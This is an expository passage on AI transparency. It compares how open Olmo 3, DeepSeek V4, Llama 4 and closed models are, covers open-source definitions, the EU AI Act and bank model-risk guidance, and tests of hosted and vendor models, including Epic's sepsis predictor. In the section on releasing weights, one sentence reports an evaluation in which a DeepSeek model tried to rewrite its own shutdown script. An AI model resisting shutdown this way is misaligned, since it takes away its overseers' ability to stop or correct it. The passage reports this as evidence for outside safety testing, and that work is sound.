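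Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns as much for publishing a chart of how its development team is organised as for disclosing the computation used in training. Researchers who ask different questions get different rankings. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine companies on what they disclose after a model's release, and put OpenAI first and Meta last. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38 of 42 points. Two of Meta's Llama models tied for third place with models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A bank worried that a vendor might change a model without notice would learn more from *Silent Updates* than from Meta's 31 points in the index.

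## Open source, open weights and closed models: what each lets others inspect

A company can describe its model, as developers do for the transparency index, or release parts of the model itself. Releasing the weights earns only a few points in the index, and some open-weight developers score below closed ones. But people who have the parts can check the company's descriptions. They can check more if they have the training code and training data as well as the weights and the architecture (the design that determines how the model uses its weights).

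### Four kinds of release

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) set out to publish everything it used to build its Olmo 3 language models. The paper *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its V4 models in April 2026. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under its own licence. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and give customers access to the models over the internet.

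| | Olmo 3 | DeepSeek V4 | Llama 4 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, including copies saved during training | Yes | Yes, after accepting the licence | No |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes, with a detailed paper | Yes, with a short description | Very little |
| Training code | Yes | Not the full pipeline | No | No |
| Training data | Yes | Broad categories only | Broad categories only | Broad categories only |
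| Evaluation results | Yes, with the testing code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terms | Apache 2.0 licence | MIT licence | Meta's own licence | Terms of service |

The releases differ most in what they disclose about training data. DeepSeek's documentation for V4 (2026) divides the data for the first stage of training into public information from the internet and licensed data from other companies, without naming a website or supplier. Meta's download page, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), lists public data, licensed data and material from Meta's own products, including public Instagram posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. A newspaper could not tell from either description whether the developer had copied its archive, but it could download Olmo 3's training data and search it.

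A release can also leave out a model that helped to train the released ones. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a review of public information about the Llama 4 family, describes a much larger "teacher" model, Behemoth, which Meta previewed but did not release with the others. Smaller models trained with a teacher's outputs can pick up its faults, but outsiders who suspect this cannot examine Behemoth.

The licences differ too. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, share and sell the material as long as they pass on the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0, which covers Olmo 3 according to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, is almost as permissive. It also grants rights to relevant patents, but users lose those rights if they sue, claiming that the work infringes a patent.

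Meta's licence for Llama 4 calls the model "proprietary". Most people can use it free, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama 4's outputs to improve another model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". A user who sues anyone on the grounds that Llama 4 infringes the user's intellectual property loses the right to use the model.

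Llama 4's acceptable use policy, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, does not grant rights to the family's multimodal models to people living in the European Union (EU) or companies based there. All Llama 4 models handle both text and images, so this restriction appears to cover the whole family. People in the EU may still use products that other companies have built with these models.

Licence terms can change between versions of a model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one addition. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains that the addition required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Moonshot then wrote its own terms for K3, and the download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a separate licence for that version. A bank that had approved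 K2's licence would have to repeat the approval process before upgrading.

### What people can do with each part

A bank with the weights can run the model offline on its own machines. Customers' details stay in the bank, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model. To reproduce a letter from March, the bank can load the same weights, but it must also have kept the software, settings and instructions it used. Even then the result may differ slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them up, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the chips are handling. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical paper, describes software that makes the same calculation give exactly the same result each time.

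Hardware is a bigger obstacle for ordinary users. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Meta offers a compressed version of Llama 4 Scout that fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip costing tens of thousands of dollars. The smaller Olmo 3 model needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a good laptop can manage. Someone who ran it on their own laptop would gain privacy and a model that never changes without warning, but probably would not understand its answers any better than a closed chatbot's.

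Researchers can use the weights to record a model's internal activity. *Olmo 3* also comes with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, as did the earlier Olmo 2. For *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), researchers took ten checkpoints of an Olmo 2 model, from after its first billion tokens of training to after about four trillion, and measured how well the model's internal activity predicted activity in the two halves of the human brain. A difference between the halves emerged as the model became competent in the formal side of language, such as grammar. The finished weights alone could not have shown when this happened. The researchers knew of no better model of that size with enough checkpoints.

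A researcher who has the training data can check whether a model saw its test questions in advance. No company in the 2025 transparency index adequately reported this. Ai2 publishes the tool it uses to find such overlaps, so others can look for any that Ai2 missed. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that less technical users can also trace individual steps in the model's reasoning. Ai2's tracing tool finds passages in the model's text that also appear word for word in the training data.

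Repeating the training takes the code, the data and a lot of money. Olmo 3's larger model learned from roughly six trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

On chips that average 390 trillion operations a second, as in the Quillon 2 example, this would take about 820,000 chip-hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour. Researchers more often reuse the parts for something new. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained a different kind of language model on Olmo 3's data and released 386 checkpoints and the order of the training data. The data's licence allows redistribution with attribution, so other researchers can reproduce the data a model was trained on at any step.

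A regulator would probably get most of what it needs from a model's weights. It could run thousands of pairs of nearly identical loan applications through the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. It can run the same test on a closed model through the developer's interface, but the developer can see the applications and may change the model during the test. Neither test would cover a bank's own instructions and filters, so the regulator would still need access to the bank's system.

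### How much data an open-source model must come with

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the best-known definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. To make that possible, the developer must release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system. The developer must also provide "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

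This description must cover all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must list any data that is publicly available or on sale, and say where to get it. The definition applies the same requirements when a company describes only its weights as open source.

The dispute is about whether a description of the data is enough. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that the definition does not require developers to release the data itself. Critics argue that without the data, people cannot reproduce a system or properly check it for security problems. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that some data cannot legally be shared. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them, and a book may be out of copyright in one country but not in another. It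 adds that if open-source developers had to publish all their data, they could train only on open data, and the Initiative expects that few systems would qualify.

The other reply, which is largely true, is that people who modify a trained model do not usually start from its training data. For example, a bank that wants a model to write better refusal letters will train the existing weights further on a few thousand good letters. But the definition also includes the freedom to study a system, and a description of the training data is much less useful for that. A researcher looking for one poisoned document, or a novelist looking for her own book, needs the text itself.

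The Initiative's answers to questions are also stricter than its definition in one respect. They require developers to share any training data that others may freely copy and reshare, whereas the definition requires only a list of public data and where to find it. Web pages disappear, so a list of addresses from 2024 may be of little use to someone trying to rebuild the model in 2030.

No one officially decides whether a system is "substantially equivalent". In an early trial of the definition, volunteers judged that an earlier OLMo model and four others passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The Open Source Initiative does not treat these results as certificates or plan to review individual systems. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* welcomes the definition but argues that somebody will need to check the systems as well as their licences.

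The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation published in 2024, replaces the pass or fail with three classes:

- Class III, "open model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and documents describing the model and its data.
- Class II, "open tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data.
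- Class I, "open science", adds the training data, the code that prepared it, checkpoints and a research paper.

Each part must come under a suitable open licence. The classes do not exactly match the Initiative's definition, which requires the code used to prepare the data but not the data itself, because the framework puts both in Class I. Olmo 3 appears to have the components needed for Class I. DeepSeek V4 might reach Class III if its two broad categories count as a description of the data, though counting them seems generous. Llama 4 would miss even Class III because of its licence.

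### Claims of openness

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University examined more than 45 generative AI systems in 2024 and found that many of those described as open source were open-weight at best. Their work continues in the online OSAI Index, which rates models on 14 points. Its entry on Meta's latest model family, *Llama 4*, reports that code is available for running the models but not for training them, and that there is no paper about them and no useful information about the data for the later stages of training. Anyone who wants to inspect the weights must accept Meta's licence and provide personal details, including their full legal name and date of birth.

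Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source for years. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant calls this "open washing" and another points to the exclusion of Europeans. The criticism is fair because a ban on some users conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, and more documentation would not resolve that conflict.

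DeepSeek's wording is less misleading. The company correctly describes MIT as an open-source licence, and V4's weights are free to use and modify. But its term for running the downloaded model, "open-source deployment", could lead readers to think they can inspect how DeepSeek trained it. V4 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition because the data information and training code are missing.

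### The EU's exemption for open-source models

In the EU, developers of models that count as open source are exempt from two of the four duties in Article 53 of the AI Act. They don't have to prepare documentation for authorities or for downstream providers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Exempt developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

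To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information on the architecture and how to use the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the developer also may not charge for the model. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users, or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses. The developer may require credit.

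Llama 4 therefore does not qualify, because of its 700-million-user limit, though Meta generally has until August 2027 to produce the documentation.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek V4 comes very close. The larger version has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives its training data as 33 trillion tokens. The first stage of training therefore took about

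6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

DeepSeek's V4 is 3% below the threshold before later training stages are counted, but the Commission's guidelines count those stages too. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding and then combined them into one, which could easily have taken V4 over the threshold. If it did, all four duties apply, along with the extra ones for systemic risk, unless DeepSeek persuades the Commission that the model does not pose such a risk. DeepSeek's public documentation already uses many of the headings in the EU's Model Documentation Form, including "distribution channels" and "required hardware".

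Open-source developers can qualify for the Act's exemption without disclosing their training code, the computing power they used, or the reasons for their design choices. The exemption would make most sense if they published what other developers must document. Closed developers must record this information and give it to the AI Office on request, but exempt developers may never write it down. The Office could therefore know less about how a model was trained if anyone can download it than if it is closed.

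The exemption also rewards companies for calling their models open source, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned. The Commission's guidelines reduce this incentive by excluding licences like Meta's, but the Act still requires much less information about data and training than the Open Source Initiative's definition does.

### Whether to release the weights

Supporters of releasing model weights cite outside scrutiny and independence from the vendor. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic face competition from cheaper models that customers can host and adapt themselves. A hospital or bank that does so can keep sensitive data on its own computers and will not lose its model if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. Security staff can use open models to defend networks they would not connect to an outside service.

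The first objection to open weights is misuse. Webster points out that anyone with enough computing power can use them for cyberattacks. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests and close accounts, but these protections don't apply when people download the weights and run the model themselves.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with DeepSeek's filters on and 40% with them off. Critics of open weights can point out that the model was riskier without its filters. Supporters can reply that open weights let outsiders measure such a difference without the developer's help.

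On December 3, 2026, about a week after that evaluation, DeepSeek published a policy on which weights it will release. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a model with an average overall score can still face restrictions.

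If a model is weaker than the best open one in an area, DeepSeek can release it under normal procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without filters and get approval from an ethics committee. If it matches the leading closed models, the company must also document that the model stays safely below certain "red lines". Each release will come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing, which is more than most open-weight developers offer.

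Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible way to estimate how much harm it would add, but it makes DeepSeek's standard depend on its least careful competitor. Once another company releases a model that is better at hacking, DeepSeek's next model can have dangerous skills and still fall into the lowest tier. The policy sets no fixed numerical limits. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for the most capable models.

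Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to make the weights themselves safer by removing hacking material from the training data before releasing them. The company says this reduced the model's hacking skills. This kind of protection is present in every downloaded copy and is harder to undo than a trained habit of refusing, although someone with the right data could teach the model what Moonshot left out.

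Developers cannot recall weights after people have copied them. Meta's licence requires users who break its terms to delete Llama 4, but Meta cannot detect copies on offline machines. If researchers find a serious flaw in a closed model, the company can correct it for everyone that day, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, and people may keep using the old one.

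It can also be hard to tell where a modified model came from. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a US Department of Homeland Security order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in purchases by federal civilian agencies. Brand and Lambert consider it unclear how the order applies to models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs. An agency would need to know a model's origins to comply, and a vendor may not disclose them.

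### Why the weights do not explain an answer

People who have all of a model's weights can reproduce every calculation behind an answer. In the simple credit score, that was enough to find the reason for a refusal, because each fact added its own number of points. Most models are not simple sums. Suppose a lender subtracts points only from applicants who have recently moved and also recently changed jobs:

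penalty = 10 × max(0, m + j − 1),

where m is 1 if the applicant has moved and 0 otherwise, j is the same for a change of job, and "max" turns negative results into zero. An applicant who has done both loses ten points. How many of those are due to the move? One answer is ten, since the whole penalty would vanish if the applicant had stayed put. Another is zero, since moving alone costs nothing. Splitting the penalty equally gives five. The formula is completely open, and it does not settle which answer belongs in the letter.

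A large language model chains together many steps like this one. DeepSeek V4's larger version uses 49 billion weights for each token, at roughly two operations per weight, so a 400-token letter takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations. Even if a bank recorded every operation, the record would not contain an explanation it could send to a customer.

Researchers can learn more by changing a fact in the application, or altering the model's internal activity, and seeing whether the letter changes. If it does, that is good evidence that what they changed mattered, but such experiments take skill and rarely account for the whole answer.

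Researchers can use open training data to check whether a phrase in the letter also appears in a document that Olmo 3 learned from, but a match doesn't prove that the model picked it up there. The phrase may have come from any of thousands of similar documents. To find out for certain what difference one document made, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, at a cost of around $1.6 million per attempt.

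## Models run by someone else: how bank supervisors treat vendor models

A bank that uses a vendor's model usually has neither the weights nor the training data, so it has to judge the model by what the vendor discloses and by how the model performs. American supervisors have given banks guidance on this since 2011, years before vendors sold language models.

### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

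On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC (2011) issued guidance that bankers call SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the other main federal bank supervisor, adopted it several years later, according to the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a retail banking lobby group.

Under SR 11-7, a bank should keep an inventory of all its models, listing what each one is for, what data it uses, who is responsible for it, and when it was last updated and last validated. Validation means checking that a model performs as expected, and the people who do it should generally not be the model's developers or users. The bank should review every model at least once a year.

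The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The bank should require the vendor to explain the model's design, supply test results and disclose its limitations. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank may have to rely more on its own tests. The bank bears the risk either way, so it cannot use the vendor's secrecy to excuse a bad model.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The agencies still call the validation of vendor models important, but they dropped the yearly review, the list of evidence to demand from vendors and the plan for losing a vendor. Banks still have a reason to plan an exit because, as the Consumer Bankers Association noted in 2025, separate guidance on suppliers covers the relationship from planning to termination. But banks are probably in a weaker bargaining position with reluctant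 vendors, because they can no longer say that supervisors specifically expect them to obtain test results.

The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too novel and fast-moving. Banks must use their own risk management to choose controls for these systems. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on the subject, but had not done so by July 9, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

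Supervisors have since filled part of the gap. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Most of those banks are far too small to be the main audience for the April guidance. The OCC's November framework covers AI used in credit decisions.

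What supervisors expect of a bank can therefore change with the type of model. If the credit vendor replaced its weighted sum with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements, the April guidance would no longer apply, even though the new model would be harder to check.

### The Bank of England's approach

British supervisors did not make this exception. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect on May 17, 2024. It covers all models, whatever the technology, at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Other banks may follow it voluntarily. Banks should also consider applying it to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions.

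A bank's board and senior managers remain responsible for models they buy, and the bank must name a senior manager responsible for overall model risk. For each vendor model, the bank should make sure that someone has validated the model to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor results using its own outcomes. KPMG (2023) adds that supervisors expect vendors' documentation to be detailed enough for the bank to validate its use of the model.

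| | US, 2011 | US, since April 2026 | UK, since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included |
| Evidence about a vendor's model | Bank should require it from the vendor | Bank should understand design, data and performance | Documents must be detailed enough for validation |
| Frequency of review | At least yearly | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's risk tier |
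| Plan for losing the vendor | Included | Left to guidance on suppliers | Left to guidance on outsourcing |

The British standard is the stricter of the two now in force, but banks have trouble meeting it for the newest models. At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, several participants said that validators could no longer expect to understand how a complex model turns inputs into outputs (Bank of England, 2026). They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Banks have an interest in lighter documentation, but the participants' argument is reasonable, since even complete access to a large model's weights would not explain its answers.

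Testing and monitoring have to be frequent to make up for this. In slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the Bank of England warned that checking every six months may not be enough for a model that keeps adjusting itself. It had also found that some banks listed AI models as low complexity in their inventories, even though their policies rated all AI models as at least medium. Those banks may test these models less than their own rules require.

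### How a bank tests a model it cannot open

RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates vendor models for banks, reports that it often cannot interview the developer or read the code, and that the documentation is often inadequate. SR 11-7 is still a good guide to what a validator can do in this position, because it describes the methods in more detail than its replacement does.

The bank starts with the vendor's evidence, and the description of the training data is often the most useful part. If the vendor trained the credit scorer on loans from large cities and the bank lends mainly to farmers, "length of residence" may predict repayment for the vendor's borrowers but not for the bank's, since most farmers rarely move.

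The bank can check this by scoring several thousand of its own past applications and comparing the scores with what happened. Ranking and accuracy need separate tests, because a model may correctly rank one group of borrowers as safer than another but predict that 2% of the safer group will default when 4% do. The bank could still use such a model if it raised the pass mark. However, the bank knows outcomes only for people who received loans, so it is much harder to detect refusals of people who would have repaid than to detect bad loans.

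The bank next does a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see how the score changes. The OCC advised changing several inputs together as well as one at a time. Suppose the model has the hidden penalty described earlier, which takes ten points from applicants who have recently both moved and changed jobs. A validator who starts with an applicant who has done neither and changes one fact at a time will never find the penalty, but changing both together will reveal it. If a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs, a validator can easily test all 190 pairs, but there are over a million possible combinations, so the validator could miss a penalty that depends on five facts at once.

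The bank can also build a second, simpler model from its own loans and examine the applications for which the two models give different results. Either model may be wrong. Similar results are reassuring, but less so if both models use the same credit bureau's records, because they will repeat the bureau's errors.

Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with results. If the model predicts that 4% of 2,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should expect 80 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is

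√(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8.8.

A count of 110 would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number, and the bank should investigate. The model may not be at fault, since a recession can make many borrowers default at once. Because a year is a long time to wait, the bank should also watch early signs such as missed first payments. It should track how often loan officers override the model. If they override it often, or if their decisions prove better than the model's, the model probably needs revision.

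Finally, the bank needs a plan in case the vendor closes, ends the contract or withdraws the model. The second model can serve as a temporary replacement if the bank has approved it in advance. The Bank of England's slides recommend considering fallback models because an AI model's performance may deteriorate faster than the bank can repair the model.

A bank that does all of this well can still miss an error that it shares with other banks. If ten banks use the same scorer, each with 2,000 borrowers, and each sees 90 defaults where the model predicted 80, the excess is only 1.1 standard deviations and would not concern any of them. Together they have 900 defaults instead of 800, an excess of 3.6 standard deviations. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern among its industry advisers, that correlated errors may become apparent only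 when someone compares firms. A supervisor could make this comparison with the banks' monitoring records, as could a vendor that collected its customers' results.

### One loan model under four arrangements

How much of this testing a bank can do, and whether it can later review a decision, depends partly on who runs the model. Under the OECD's four combinations of licence and management, the credit scorer would give the bank these powers:

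| Arrangement | Who can inspect the model? | Who can freeze a version? | Who can keep full logs? | Can the bank re-run a refusal from March? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source, self-managed | Anyone | The bank | The bank | Yes |
| Open-source, third-party managed | Anyone can inspect the published version; only the host can see what it runs | The host | The host; the bank can record what it sends and receives | Only on a published copy, which may differ from what the host ran |
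| Proprietary, self-managed | The vendor; the bank can test it | The bank, while its licence lasts | The bank | Yes, while its licence lasts |
| Proprietary, third-party managed | The vendor; the bank can test it | The vendor | The vendor; the bank can record what it sends and receives | Only if the vendor kept the old version |

Even with a self-managed model, the bank must save each application's inputs and turn off automatic updates.

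When a decision is disputed, who manages the model can matter more than the model's licence. Suppose the pass mark is 92 and a loan applicant scored 66 in March, including 15 points for eight months at her address. In September she proves that she had lived there for twenty years. The version of the model used in March gives 45 points for that, which would have raised her score to 96, so the bank should have approved the loan.

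If the vendor hosts the model and replaced it in June with a version that gives residence less weight, the corrected application might now score 88, and the bank would wrongly conclude that the mistake had made no difference. A bank with the proprietary March version on its own server would get the right answer without seeing the code. If the bank instead used a hosted open-source model, it might get the wrong answer because the host had altered the model without telling anyone, even though anyone could download the code.

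The licence matters more when a bank wants to leave its vendor, since a proprietary vendor can refuse to let the bank move the model to another host. Even an open licence helps the bank review a past decision only if the bank knows which version of the model was used.

### When the hosted model is not the one on the label

Hosts have reasons to alter the models they run. They can save money by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization), and they may also retrain a model or add a hidden statistical watermark that identifies its text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, offered by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could compare each hosted version with the original, and they found that 11 of the 31 differed.

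Language models choose words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question do not prove that two models are different. Gao and colleagues gave the hosted and original models the same tasks, such as continuing a passage from Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per task from each. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character. In simplified form, they then calculated

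D = H + R − 2C,

where H is the average similarity between two of the host's answers, R is the average between two of the original model's answers, and C is the average between one answer from each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If H is 60, R is 50 and C is 45, D is 20. The researchers flagged a host only when D was too large to be a plausible result of chance. They compared each host with the original at two common levels of numerical precision and flagged it only if it differed from both, so ordinary rounding would not count against it.

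All four of Perplexity's versions failed, as did three of Amazon's. Four of the nine companies passed every test. Chance should have produced less than one false alarm among the 31, so it cannot explain the failures. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Only two companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantization, and its versions passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication. The researchers released their software, and each test cost less than $1, so a sceptical reader could afford to repeat the audit on today's services.

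A failed test means that the output is different, though not necessarily worse. On coding tasks, D correlated moderately with the size of the differences in accuracy. Even a harmless change matters to a bank if it makes the bank's validation out of date.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. The models one service offered as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from OpenAI's official versions on mathematics and science questions. A large bank would probably not buy from such a service, but one of its small software suppliers might. According to the paper, a service that passes may still be serving a different model, because the test covers only the questions asked.

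A bank can't compare a proprietary model with published weights, but it can compare the model with its own earlier behaviour. Credit scorers are easier to check than language models because the same application should always get the same score. The bank could save 200 applications and their scores on the day it validates the model, and resubmit them every night. If an update changed the scores of 2% of applicants, the chance that all 200 randomly chosen applications would miss it is

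0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%.

If an update affected only one applicant in a thousand, the bank would have an 82% chance of missing it. The bank would need about 3,000 saved applications to reduce that chance to 5%.

### Vendors' objections and what a contract can do

Becker's *Black box blues*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks under pressure from the Federal Reserve asked vendors to open their models to validators, and that the vendors largely refused. Trade secrecy is a reasonable reason to withhold code, but a poor reason to withhold test results and known limitations. A bank needs that information to use the product safely, and it reveals much less than code does about how the vendor built the product.

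Some vendors argue that the guidance doesn't apply to them. The cybersecurity company Proofpoint, in *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products*, maintained that SR 11-7 did not require validation of its products because the company does not build financial models. This reading is too narrow, at least for the guidance now in force, which covers complex methods based on statistical theory as well as financial theory. A program that estimates the probability that an email is malicious could count as a model, though a bank could reasonably test it less thoroughly than a model that decides who gets a loan.

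Vendors can also fairly object to the workload. A company with 400 customers may receive 400 questionnaires about the same model. It could instead commission one independent validation and give every customer the report. Fryzel, a partner at the law firm Chapman and Cutler, recommended that banks' contracts require the vendor either to validate the model or to supply an independent report. Each bank would still have to check that the model suits its own borrowers, and should ask who chose and paid the validator.

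General AI frameworks deal with suppliers more briefly. NIST's framework encourages organisations to monitor the risks of third-party systems and to plan for failures in high-risk ones. AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire that the British government drafted in 2024, asks companies whether they request documentation from their suppliers and whether they receive it. The second question is useful because a bank could otherwise report that it had a process in place even if its vendors had sent nothing.

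A contract can give a bank with a hosted model most of the control it would have over a model on its own server. For the credit scorer, the vendor would need to agree to:

- attach a version number to every score;
- give notice of each change, early enough for the bank to test the new version alongside the old one;
- keep old versions, and the records needed to re-run them, for as long as the bank may have to defend its decisions;
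- allow the bank to run its own tests, including the nightly one; and
- help the bank move to another supplier when the contract ends.

A large bank may be able to insist on these terms, but a small one that buys a standard service from a leading AI company probably can't. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables reported that AI providers' uneven knowledge of financial rules slowed negotiations. Several suggested that the Bank bring the two industries together to agree on minimum standards for suppliers. This would help small banks most, because they could ask for the standard terms without negotiating them. Some participants also expected switching providers to become harder as banks built AI agents into more of their work, so a bank has more leverage before it signs its first contract than at renewal.

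## A hospital's sepsis predictor and the US rule on what clinicians can see

American hospitals often get predictive models from the vendor of their medical records software. One large vendor, Epic Systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

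The software works out a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using information already in the patient's record. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

The first version was a logistic regression, a close relative of the simple credit score. It converted the same kind of weighted sum, here of facts about the patient, into a probability:

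p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where b is a constant. The weights were the same at every hospital.

### What Epic reported and what Michigan found

Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It told customers that the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

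Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had properly tested it. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in JAMA Internal Medicine. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 with what happened to the patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

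The researchers also considered alerting staff at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that score, the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it catches) was 33%, so it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It would still have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) was 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

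Even that overstates how much the alerts would have helped, because clinicians had often spotted the sepsis themselves. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up and left out the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. It said the threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Epic's point is fair in that a higher threshold would produce fewer alerts, but it would also have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain the gap between the AUROC of 0.63 and Epic's figures, because the AUROC measures performance across all thresholds.

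Epic also said that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs on their own systems. If so, a hospital's specialists knew more about this model than a bank usually knows about a vendor's model, but they still might not have known that it would miss two thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

Results at other hospitals differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals where it tested the model, but they were a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

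### The second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. This is much harder to follow than a weighted sum. Hospitals can train the model on their own past patients.

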